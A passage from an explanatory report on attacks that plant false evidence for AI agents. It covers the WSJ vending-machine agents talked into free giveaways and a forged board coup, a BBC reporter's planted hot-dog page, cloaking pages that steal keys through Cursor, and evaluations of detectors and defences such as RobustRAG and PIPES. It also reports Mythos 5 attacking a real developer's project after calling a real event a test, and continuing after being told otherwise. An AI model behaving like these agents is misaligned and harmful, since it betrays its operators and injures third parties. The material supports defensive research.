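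Gamblers interfered with weather records long before AI. The historian Jamie Pietruska collects examples in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In 1871, the New York Times reported that people betting on rainfall sometimes blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature, and in St. Louis they altered reports that messenger boys were carrying to newspapers.

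Only the blocked pipe is staged evidence in the strict sense, because the gauge correctly measured the little water that reached it. The bribes corrupted the person who kept the record, and the altered messages resemble the Man-in-the-Tool attack that Zhan and colleagues describe. The Weather Bureau responded to the altered messages by asking newspapers to refuse any report with erasures. This check could detect a changed message but not a blocked gauge.

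Pietruska also quotes a newspaper's view that rain betting in 19th-century India left "no opportunity for cheating", because everyone could see whether it was raining. The Paris bets, by contrast, depended on a reading from one unattended instrument.

### A boardroom coup by PDF

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small snack shop in their newsroom. The start-up Andon Labs built the system. Claudius started with $1,000, decided what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the chat service Slack. The columnist Joanna Stern, who stocked the shelves, describes the test in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

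The shop was a cabinet and a fridge, with no sensors or locks. Claudius could search the web and see purchases that customers entered on a touch screen, but it depended on people to tell it most of what happened in the office.

The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It followed its rules while only a few people were chatting with it, and wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any circumstances. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius announced a two-hour event when everything would be free.

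Another journalist, Rob Barry, then prolonged the giveaway by telling Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing somebody's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. The rule did not exist, but Claudius cut every price to zero. By then it had also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and it was more than $1,000 in debt.

For the second version, Anthropic switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Seymour ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests again.

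Long returned with forged documents. A PDF purported to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, and that this purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. Invented minutes of a board meeting named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit.

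Both agents responded sensibly at first. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and looked like attempted fraud. Seymour instructed Claudius to accept nothing until one of four named colleagues confirmed that the meeting took place. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything became free again. Stern doesn't reproduce the messages in which Seymour changed position, and doesn't mention anyone confirming the meeting.

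Seymour's proposed check would have been weak even if the agents had insisted on it. One of the four people Seymour suggested asking was Stern, who was running the test, and her colleagues were enjoying the attempt to outwit the machine, so confirmation from them would only have appeared independent.

The coup and the earlier giveaway relied on different kinds of deception. In the giveaway, Long used a Soviet story to give the model a new identity and pressed it over many messages until it gave in, which is closer to a jailbreak. The coup used forged minutes that made a false claim about who controlled the shop. If the claim had been true, giving the stock away would have been right, so the minutes are closer to staged evidence, although they also contained orders. Stern describes the document as obviously AI-generated, and Claudius recognised the problem at once, but the agents later abandoned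 that correct judgement.

Long may not have needed the forged documents. Barry had got the same result from the first version by typing a false statement into the chat. The second version had a stronger model and a supervisor, and nobody tried a false statement alone on it under the same conditions, so the two episodes can't show how much a forged PDF adds.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because weeks of messages had filled its context. If so, the coup also depended on the accumulated conversation, much like the first giveaway. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the test, said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude that customers use. Both models are now old. The losses were real but small, and the facts are well documented because Stern watched the events and published some of the agents' messages.

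### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a 2026 championship in South Dakota that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear.

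Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were all repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini reproduced the text almost word for word. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so Germain's page filled a data void.

Unlike the audits of the Pravda network, this small test shows where the chatbots got the falsehood. Nobody had published anything about a South Dakota championship before Germain invented it, so the chatbots' answers must have come from his page.

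Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the story. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. A single test cannot show which, because Claude would also not have repeated the story if its search had never returned the page.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and OpenAI told him they knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it. The answers soon changed. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the summary listed none and stated that none were known for it. ChatGPT at first made up a ranking of famous reporters, which it presented as hypothetical. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT described Germain's article as misleading or humorous and linked to it.

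Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had intervened. They may have, but an unchanged chatbot could also have given a better answer because the web had changed. The BBC had published an article explaining the hoax, and other sites had written about it, so a search now returned pages that contradicted the original. Google's summary mentioned a misinformation case involving a technology journalist.

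The publicity may have helped the false claim at first. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her in first place at a later contest, but the AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had raised his claim's ranking in search results, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. Marc Faddoul suggested that press coverage might have had the same effect on Pravda sites.

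Germain also wrote a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. After the BBC article came out, the presenter of Scientific American's podcast searched for them while interviewing him. Google's summary described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami who kept three spinning. The search is useful evidence because someone other than the page's author ran it and read out the result.

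Gizmodo repeats several commercial examples from Germain's reporting that suggest others use the technique for money. An AI tool falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the recommended companies. Only the gummies are a clear case of staged evidence, because the claims in the press releases may be true even though the sources are biased.

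Companies also publish lists of the best products in their field and rank their own first. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that search specialists had noticed AI answers citing such lists as authorities by May 2025. Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cites such a list in about 44% of cases when people ask for the best option, but he was quoting an unnamed study from memory.

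In May 2026, Google extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results, as Gizmodo explains in *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. The change gives Google a stated basis for penalising pages like Germain's once it finds them. The policy doesn't apply to ChatGPT or other companies' products.

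### Cost and selection

A single success proves that an attack was possible on the day it happened, and most of these were cheap.

| Case | What it took | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Phones in a cart, Berlin | 99 borrowed and hired phones; 20 in a later repetition | The artist posted a video |
| Cones on robotaxis, San Francisco | One traffic cone per car | The activists posted a video |
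| Airport sensor, Paris | A $119 bet on the second evening and, if tampering is confirmed, a way to heat a roadside instrument | Meteorologists and other bettors noticed the readings |
| Vending machine, The Wall Street Journal | Two forged documents | The newspaper published the story |
| Hot-dog article, BBC | 20 minutes and a personal website | The reporter published the story |

None of these methods required access to the target's software or much technical skill. Weckert's was the most expensive because he had to gather the phones. An attacker who spends only 20 minutes on a page can make many of them, so the attack can succeed even if most pages fail.

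These cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed. In four of the five, the people responsible wanted an audience and chose targets that would make a good story. Someone who tried a similar trick and failed would usually have had nothing to publish. Notopoulos is an exception because Germain's success had made her failure interesting.

When failures go unpublished, case reports can make a method look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 40 people each plant a false page, and each page has a 5% chance of fooling a chatbot. On average, two will succeed. If only those two write about it, readers will see two successes and no failures, just as they would if only two people had tried and the method always worked.

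Successful attacks can also go unreported. Whoever profited from the Paris spikes had no reason to disclose them, and the case came to light because a jump of five degrees in 12 minutes on a cooling evening was easy to notice. An extra degree on a warm afternoon could decide a bet between two neighbouring temperatures but might look like ordinary weather. Attacks therefore look rarer than they are, and because failures also go unpublished, they look more reliable too. Nobody outside the companies has the records needed to estimate how many successes or failures are missing.

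Counting entries in an incident catalogue doesn't solve the problem, because a catalogue can include tests. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, lists The Wall Street Journal's vending machine, although Anthropic had set it up as a test and invited the journalists to take part.

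## How well staged evidence can be detected

People noticed the Paris temperature spikes partly because no other station nearby had recorded them. A detector protecting an AI agent can look for similar anomalies in the text the agent reads, the searches it runs, the report it writes or the publication pattern of the material. The total variation limit applies to all these detectors, but only tests can show how much each one catches.

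### Incoming text

Some attacks on document stores use strings that software has optimised to fool the system. These strings look garbled, so a filter can catch them by discarding text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model scores as hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter on WARP's planted passages, which GPT-4o mini had written. They scored 300 snippets of user-generated content with planted text added and 300 ordinary snippets of the same length, using three measures based on GPT-2 models from 2019. The planted snippets were more predictable than the ordinary ones on all three measures, so the filter would tend to discard genuine posts and keep planted ones.

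Reversing the filter to discard unusually fluent text would help only a little. The three measures had AUROCs between 0.615 and 0.675. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Perplexity filters also did poorly against GEO rewriting. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), they caught only the machine-optimised strings, while every other attack made the text more predictable than the original. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested rewrites that kept a page's facts unchanged. A filter removed eight manipulated documents from the top five results, but four others moved up into the top five, so the total fell only from 345 to 341.

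Luo and colleagues tested a detector in which Qwen3.8-Flash checked each page the agent fetched and discarded any that contained instructions to an AI. It removed every page with an instruction and no honest pages. But it flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, which contain no instructions, and the attacker's product remained the top pick in 20% of runs, combining results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the dense and sparse webs. The checks also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in each run by about 69%.

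A third approach is to look for persuasive devices. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score texts on five of them: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. They tested this detector on 1,152 attacks written with the GEO method CORE. It caught 89.6% of attacks that added step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those that added invented reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. A perplexity filter caught 3% to 5% of the attacks.

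In these tests, some planted text without instructions was easy to detect, but the detection rate depended heavily on the text's style. On product listings, the detector caught 98% of the reasoning attacks and 100% of the reviews. On informational web passages, where the arguments sounded less like a sales pitch, it caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the reviews. It flagged 70% of product descriptions with invented expert quotations, but less than 3% of those with added statistics or a more confident tone.

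By design, the scores do not depend on whether a claim is true, so a calmly worded falsehood can pass, and neutral wording misled agents most often in the POTEMKIN experiments. The SCI-Defense results may also overstate how well the detector works because GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the attacks, although GPT-4o gave similar verdicts on a smaller sample. The authors' affiliations include TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the detector.

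A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor filter. SCI-Defense had an AUROC of 0.95 on descriptions with invented citations, but flagged only 13% of them at the threshold that kept false alarms near 1%. In *GEO-Bench*, a language-model judge had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on several attacks, but no single filter with a fixed false-positive rate removed every effective attack.

Loosening the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more honest sellers. Even at the strict setting, more than half of the flagged listings would be honest if one listing in 100 were manipulated. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their own products, while a lenient one favours whoever can produce the most content.

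Zhang and colleagues estimated how many extra model calls it would take to screen WARP's snippets with a model, but they did not test how accurate the screening would be. Screening only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to the number of calls, and screening everything would add 33% to 61%.

Blocking user-generated content avoids having to judge each passage. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, the agent retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the abstract describes the blocking as degrading them. The researchers caution that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes, so it may miss the loss of first-hand experience. The agent can also still retrieve false pages from sites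 that aren't blocked.

### The agent's searches

Agenda seeding often shows in the agent's behaviour, because the agent starts searching for a measurement the user never mentioned. Luo and colleagues tried to block these searches with root-query anchoring. Software converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scores its similarity to the user's original question. The agent drops any follow-up query that scores below a threshold, which the researchers set to keep 90% of follow-up queries when there was no attack.

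The agent searched for the invented measurement in 54.4% of runs, down from 75.6%, but the attacker's product was still its top pick in 20%.

One reason is that ordinary research also moves away from the original question. Someone comparing portable power stations might reasonably go on to search for battery chemistry or fan noise. The median similarity was 0.60 for follow-up queries in runs without an attack and 0.42 for queries that named the invented measurement, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. The threshold removed 39.2% of the queries about the invented measurement and 9.1% of the normal ones. Raising it to 0.42 would still let through half of the queries about the invented measurement and discard more of the normal ones.

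Blocking follow-up searches also comes too late if the first round has already found the attacker's test results. With no defence in place, this happened in 40% of runs on the dense web and 82% on the sparse one. The defences that did lower the attack's success rate, verification prompts and provenance tagging, change how the agent weighs what it has found.

Root-query anchoring had looked more promising in FORGE, a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues. According to Luo and colleagues, it reduced the infection rate in that study from 38.5% to 18.3%, although the test covered only ten queries. FORGE's attack spreads by steering the agent's later subtasks, so blocking stray queries may help more against it than against pages the agent finds immediately.

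### The finished report

A planted claim, such as a mention of an invented restaurant, can take up only one sentence of a finished report, and the agent writes that sentence in the same style as the true ones around it. Co-STORM's reports averaged about 550 words and 15 citations. A reader who checked three of 15 citations at random would have a one-in-five chance of checking the one that supports the planted claim, and even then would find the claim on the cited page. Luo and colleagues call this "citation laundering".

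Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoned reports looked unusual as a whole. They compared each report that mentioned the invented item with the report the same system wrote on the same question without an attack. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89 across the three systems, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. The pairs with a poisoned report also scored higher on a second measure, which compares individual words in context.

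A stricter comparison might make the poisoned reports look less normal. The test compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, but it compared clean reports with each other across different questions. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Still, the test suggests that a filter looking for reports that are unusual for their topic would miss most of these attacks. A real defender would also have no clean version to compare against unless they already knew which page to leave out.

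### Patterns of publication

Someone who stages evidence on a large scale has to publish many items, and the pattern across them may reveal the staging even when each item looks normal. Researchers rarely know which real accounts are coordinated, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) created their own campaigns in *TeleTwin*. They added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to an archive of messages about conflicts in the Middle East from 195 real channels on Telegram, a messaging platform. A language model wrote each invented channel's posts, some ordinary and some promoting a fictitious story.

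The table shows how well four kinds of detector separated the invented channels from the real ones.

| Signal | Campaign that the detector catches | AUROC | Campaign that weakens or defeats it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own paraphrase | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About chance |
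| Timing | Channels post within five minutes of one another | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread their posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Each channel promotes the story four times a day | 1.00 | Each channel makes one vague post about it a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can easily reword posts, stagger them and leave out links, which defeats the first three detectors. The fourth kept working despite all these changes, and even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Against the slow campaigns, its AUROC remained high, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one that belonged to the campaign.

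False alarms also affected some political groups more than others. At the threshold that caught 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another can look coordinated. *Infini-News* (2026) points out the same problem with news sites, where identical articles may come from a covert campaign or ordinary syndication.

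Careless operators are easier to catch. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), researchers searched a platform for AI agents for accounts that posted in huge volumes, in rapid bursts, in sync or with near-duplicate text. They flagged 66% of 174,458 accounts as puppets, and a manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94%. That check measures how often a flag was right, but not how many puppets went unflagged. Most of the flags came from duplicate text or posts less than a second apart, and a careful operator can avoid both.

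Links between websites can also reveal coordination. In *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025), researchers analysed links around the Pravda network and found tight groups of sites that all promoted one another, as in link farms built to raise search rankings. But they already knew which network to examine. Once investigators have identified a network, developers can block it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes excluding Pravda sites from a language model's training data.

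A small attack gives these methods little to measure. Agenda seeding needed only three pages on three new sites.

### Pages that only agents see

A site can avoid detection by cloaking, which means showing agents one page and everyone else another. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a server that checks each visitor for signs of an agent, such as traces of browser-automation software, a network address in a data centre or a form filled in instantly. If it finds them, it sends the altered page. People and known security crawlers receive a harmless one.

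Zychlinski tested an altered web page on the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page asked the agent to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's machine, and the attack worked on all three models. This was prompt injection because the page contained an instruction, but a server could deliver a false price or test result in the same way.

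Sites can recognise some agents more easily than others. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that Gemini and Perplexity typically fetch pages with simplified requests, which look different from those of a person's browser. Agents that operate a full browser can be harder to spot, because many identify themselves only as a common type of browser, according to *FP-Agent* (2026).

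A defender can look for cloaking by fetching the page again while posing as an ordinary visitor and comparing the two versions, as AIR did in its benchmark of search services. Luo and colleagues propose doing the same for pages cited in a report. The comparison isn't conclusive, because legitimate pages also change between visits and a cloaking server may recognise the checker and send it a matching version. Zychlinski suggests using crawlers that vary their apparent identity, as the existing tool PhishParrot does to expose phishing sites.

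None of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey examined cloaking aimed at agents. Zychlinski leaves a large-scale search for such cloaking to future work.

### Mistaking real events for staged ones

AI developers and evaluators also stage scenarios to test models, and a model that becomes too suspicious may treat a real event as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 made this mistake during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. It tried to insert malicious code into a project run by a real software developer outside the exercise, and referred to its human targets as "personas".

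Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later asked the model whether the developer was real and catalogued its faulty reasons for answering no. About 90% of the answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and 83% cited a profile that mentioned AI tools. Both are common among real developers, so they are little evidence of staging. In 12% of answers, the model treated the correct date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

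Clearer evidence did not stop the attack. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the developer was real, and then resumed the task in a simulation. With all 16, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Every faulty reason supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore interpret the behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning", which better detection of staged evidence would not correct on its own.

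False suspicion also occurs outside formal tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined real conversations wrongly identified as evaluations and found that they mostly involved users informally testing what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments.

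## Defensive design and what tests of it show

Detectors miss much staged evidence, and a model that suspects staging everywhere makes other mistakes. Developers can also design the rest of the system so that a false item does less damage after the agent reads it. Some designs make the agent check or weigh what it reads, and others limit how it can act on beliefs it has not confirmed.

### Checking claims

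Schlichtkrull argues that agents should fact-check what they retrieve, and proposes a five-step process modelled on automated fact-checking, a research field that tries to reproduce professional fact-checkers' work in software.

1. **Claim prioritisation.** The agent decides which claims deserve a check, since each check costs time and money. It can skip a claim if little depends on it or if the answer is nearly certain.
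2. **Evidence retrieval.** It searches for evidence for and against the claim, including fact-checks that people have already published.
3. **Source criticism.** It finds out who is making the claim and how reliable they are.
4. **Veracity analysis.** It decides whether to believe the claim, and follows a set rule if it finds no evidence or the evidence conflicts.
5. **Communication.** It tells the user what it accepted or rejected, and why.

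The reseller's £100 ticket, with its promised 90% refund, is cheaper than the rival's £60 ticket only if the reseller pays the refund, so the agent should check that promise. It could look for customers who received refunds and find out how long the company has existed. If it finds no evidence to support the promise, a sensible rule would be to treat the promise as worthless, compare full prices and buy the £60 ticket.

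Schlichtkrull tested part of this process on the 19 models that had passed on most of the 60 misleading documents. Some runs added a sentence refuting the document, some added a critical description of its source, and some added both.

| Added to the misleading document | Documents passed on, average of 19 models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 61.7–98.3% |
| Fact-check | 39% | 3.3–76.7% |
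| Source warning | 15% | 0–50% |
| Both | 5% | 0–31.7% |

With both a source warning and a fact-check added, eight models did not pass anything on. Command R+ did worst, at 31.7%. The source warning worked better than the fact-check for every model, perhaps because it cast doubt on the whole document.

These results show that models can use a correct check, but a real agent would have to find one itself. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems reach the right verdict on only 60–65% of real-world claims. If these models found the correct check for 60% of false claims and nothing for the rest, they would on average still repeat nearly 60% of all the false claims. The experiment also included no honest documents, so it could not show how often a mistaken warning would make a model discard true information.

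Published fact-checks help most with old falsehoods, which people often repeat, and least with new ones, such as a fake appeal in the hours after an earthquake. For charity appeals, the US Federal Trade Commission recommends finding out who runs the campaign and searching for earlier uses of its photographs. Schlichtkrull points out that current fact-checking systems are weak at both. Some frauds contain no false claim to check until it is too late, as when a seller builds a good record and then disappears with the money. For these, Schlichtkrull suggests that agents estimate the risk of trusting the source.

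An attacker can also plant support for a false claim where the agent will look when it checks the claim. The check then fails for the same reason as the original search, unless the agent can tell which sources are independent.

### Weighing sources

Luo and colleagues tested two ways of making an agent weigh its sources more carefully. They tested both against their agenda seeding attack, in which an attacker invents a measurement on which a mediocre product scores best.

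One defense was a verification prompt that told the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust measurements that only a few sites or promotional pages reported, and draw conclusions only from claims that several independent sources supported.

The other was provenance tagging, which records how the agent came to read each page. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned, such as the "Transient Load Stability Index", the software labels the resulting pages as the product of a single source. The agent may read these pages, but its recommendation must not depend on a criterion that only they support.

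The table combines 160 runs per condition with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| | No defence | Verification prompt | Provenance tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's product is the top pick | 20% | 8.8% | 15% |
| The same, with a second bait site | 18.8% | 6.9% | 17.5% |
| Best product is the top pick, under attack | 73.1% | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| Best product is the top pick, no attack | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |

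The verification prompt more than halved the attack's success rate, but largely by making the agents less likely to choose at all. Under attack, 22.5% of runs ended without a top pick. So did 12.5% of runs without an attack, where all the evidence was genuine and the right answer was clear.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker has staged evidence for one question in 100, then at the rates above, over 10,000 questions, the prompt would prevent about 11 recommendations of the attacker's product but also about 1,360 correct recommendations on questions nobody had attacked. A missing recommendation usually does less harm than a bad one, so the prompt may still suit a few high-stakes decisions, but it would be a poor default for shopping.

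Provenance tagging did no harm in the runs without an attack, but it helped much less against attacks because it activated in only 21.2% of attacked runs. In many of the other attacked runs, the first round of searching had already returned the attacker's test results.

The tagging was also easy to evade. When the researchers replaced one of the attacker's three pages with a second buying guide on another site, two sites mentioned the measurement and the software no longer treated it as one source's idea. Counting sites is therefore open to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several independent sources. Luo and colleagues suggest using better evidence of whether sources are independent, such as links between publishers, a page's editing history and the date a concept first appeared.

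An agent can also refuse whole categories of source. When Zhang and colleagues blocked user-generated content, Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the lost pages, and its reports cited an average of 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The measured loss of quality was small, but the loss is probably larger on subjects where customers' experience is the best evidence, such as how hard it is to cancel a contract.

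### Isolating sources and combining their answers

Some defences change how the system combines documents, so that a single planted document has limited influence whatever it contains. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such defence, RobustRAG, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, and an attacker has planted one that says it is Mount Fuji. An ordinary system gives the model all ten at once, and the planted passage can sway the answer. RobustRAG instead has the model answer ten times, each time from one passage. It drops the "I don't know" answers, extracts keywords from the rest and counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes a final answer using only the keywords that reach a threshold count, without seeing the passages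 again.

For short questions, the threshold is a fifth of the number of answers, up to three. If all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in two of them, so "Fuji" is excluded. If only five passages yield an answer, one appearance is enough and "Fuji" is kept. The protection is therefore weakest when few sources contain relevant information.

A single passage can raise the count of any keyword by at most one. The researchers can therefore list every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, generate an answer from each set and check them all. If every answer is correct, they can certify the question, meaning that nothing the attacker writes in that passage will produce a wrong answer. This holds even if the attacker knows the question and every detail of the defence. (A second version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions word by word instead of counting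 keywords.)

When one passage in ten was planted, Xiang and colleagues could certify 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the version. The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, both from 2023.

A question without a certificate may still get the right answer under attack. On one set of 100 current-affairs questions, false facts in the style of PoisonedRAG reduced the accuracy of an undefended Mistral system from 69% to 16%. With the keyword defence, accuracy under the same attack was 72%, although the researchers could certify only 38% of the questions. The defence also reduced how often the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, from 80% to 15%.

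RobustRAG's guarantee depends on useful honest passages outnumbering planted ones. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero. Those five passages can all come from one author, so an attacker with enough websites can defeat the defence. The guarantee also covers only questions that one passage can answer, so it does not extend to the repeated searches of a deep-research agent. Depending on the task and version, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an undefended system.

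Reducing passages to keywords also discards information, which hurts long answers most. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full text instead. It also answers from each passage separately, but a second model then judges which answers contradict each other. The system selects the largest group of passages whose answers are all compatible, and the main model writes its final answer from that group. If two groups are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked search results.

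The difference was clear when GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, wrote short biographies that another model graded out of 100.

| Condition | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Attack in the top result | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Attack in the tenth result | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

The attacks in this table used hidden instructions. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted falsehoods.

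They also prove that a planted passage's chance of surviving falls exponentially as the number of passages grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the contradiction detector is accurate enough. The accuracy requirement is strict. With eight honest passages, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest answers, and with 40, in fewer than about 1.3%.

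The method assumes that a planted passage leads to an answer that contradicts the honest ones. That assumption is reasonable in the Mount Fuji case but less so for agenda seeding, where the attacker's buying guide agrees with the honest reviews about which product is best. The filter would probably keep the guide, but it might remove the laboratory report that favours the attacker's product if the model read the report as recommending a different product.

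Preferring highly ranked results assumes that high positions are harder for attackers to reach. Search engines do make this difficult for new pages, but WARP gets around this by editing pages that already rank well. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini with ReliabilityRAG was right 65.4% of the time when the attack was in the tenth result and 59.6% when it was in the first.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another provably robust method of combining passages. They observe that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the subject.

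### What each source is entitled to establish

An agent can outvote a false source only when several others cover the same point, and it often has only one source. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) uses a check that works on a single tool response. The check tests whether the person who controls each part of the response has the authority to make the claim in it.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The platform rates Honest Bowl 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9. Each restaurant can edit its own descriptive tags, and Attacker Noodles uses a tag to claim that its platform rating is now 4.9. If the agent accepts the tag as a rating, it orders from the wrong restaurant. A safety filter that reviews the order will not flag it, because the order would be what the user wanted if the agent's beliefs were true.

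PIPES runs two checks on the response before the agent sees it. One compares each part with the kind of information it should contain. For example, a tag should describe the food, not report a platform rating. The other detects conflicts between sources and prevents a less trusted source from overriding a more trusted one, so the restaurant cannot correct the platform's figure. In the tests, PIPES deleted any part that failed either check.

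For a structured response such as a restaurant listing, developers can write these rules in advance, field by field. Emails and web pages can be about anything, so PIPES uses the agent's recent steps to work out what to expect. If the agent has opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a code-hosting site, PIPES rejects any message that claims to provide the code but doesn't come from GitHub's address.

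Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an attacker who could rewrite one part of a response up to ten times. After each failure, the attacker saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. This is an unusually demanding test. Luo and colleagues surveyed 34 studies, of which 14 evaluated a defence, but hardly any of those adapted the attack to it.

The table averages the results for Gemma 4 31B over three sets of tasks from each of two benchmarks.

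| Defence | Successful attacks, VitaBench | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Model that reviews each action | 38.6% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 19.1% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT, which combines filtering with a plan of permitted actions | 17.9% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 100% |

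Across all six sets, PIPES reduced the attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models performed about as well on ordinary tasks with PIPES as without it.

These are the best results of any defence in this section, but they cover a narrower problem than staged evidence as a whole. PIPES checks a source's authority but not whether its claims are true. The reseller's refund promise would pass, because a reseller is the proper source for its own refund terms and no better source contradicts it. PIPES also accepts the platform's rating, so it would not stop fake customer reviews that raised that rating. The researchers did not test attackers who controlled several parts of a response at once. They also had to write many of the field rules themselves, because existing tools rarely specify who controls each field.

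### Redundant sensors and signed records

The distinction between authority and truth also applies to physical instruments. The weather station at the Paris airport was the proper source for the temperature, and the bets depended on that one instrument.

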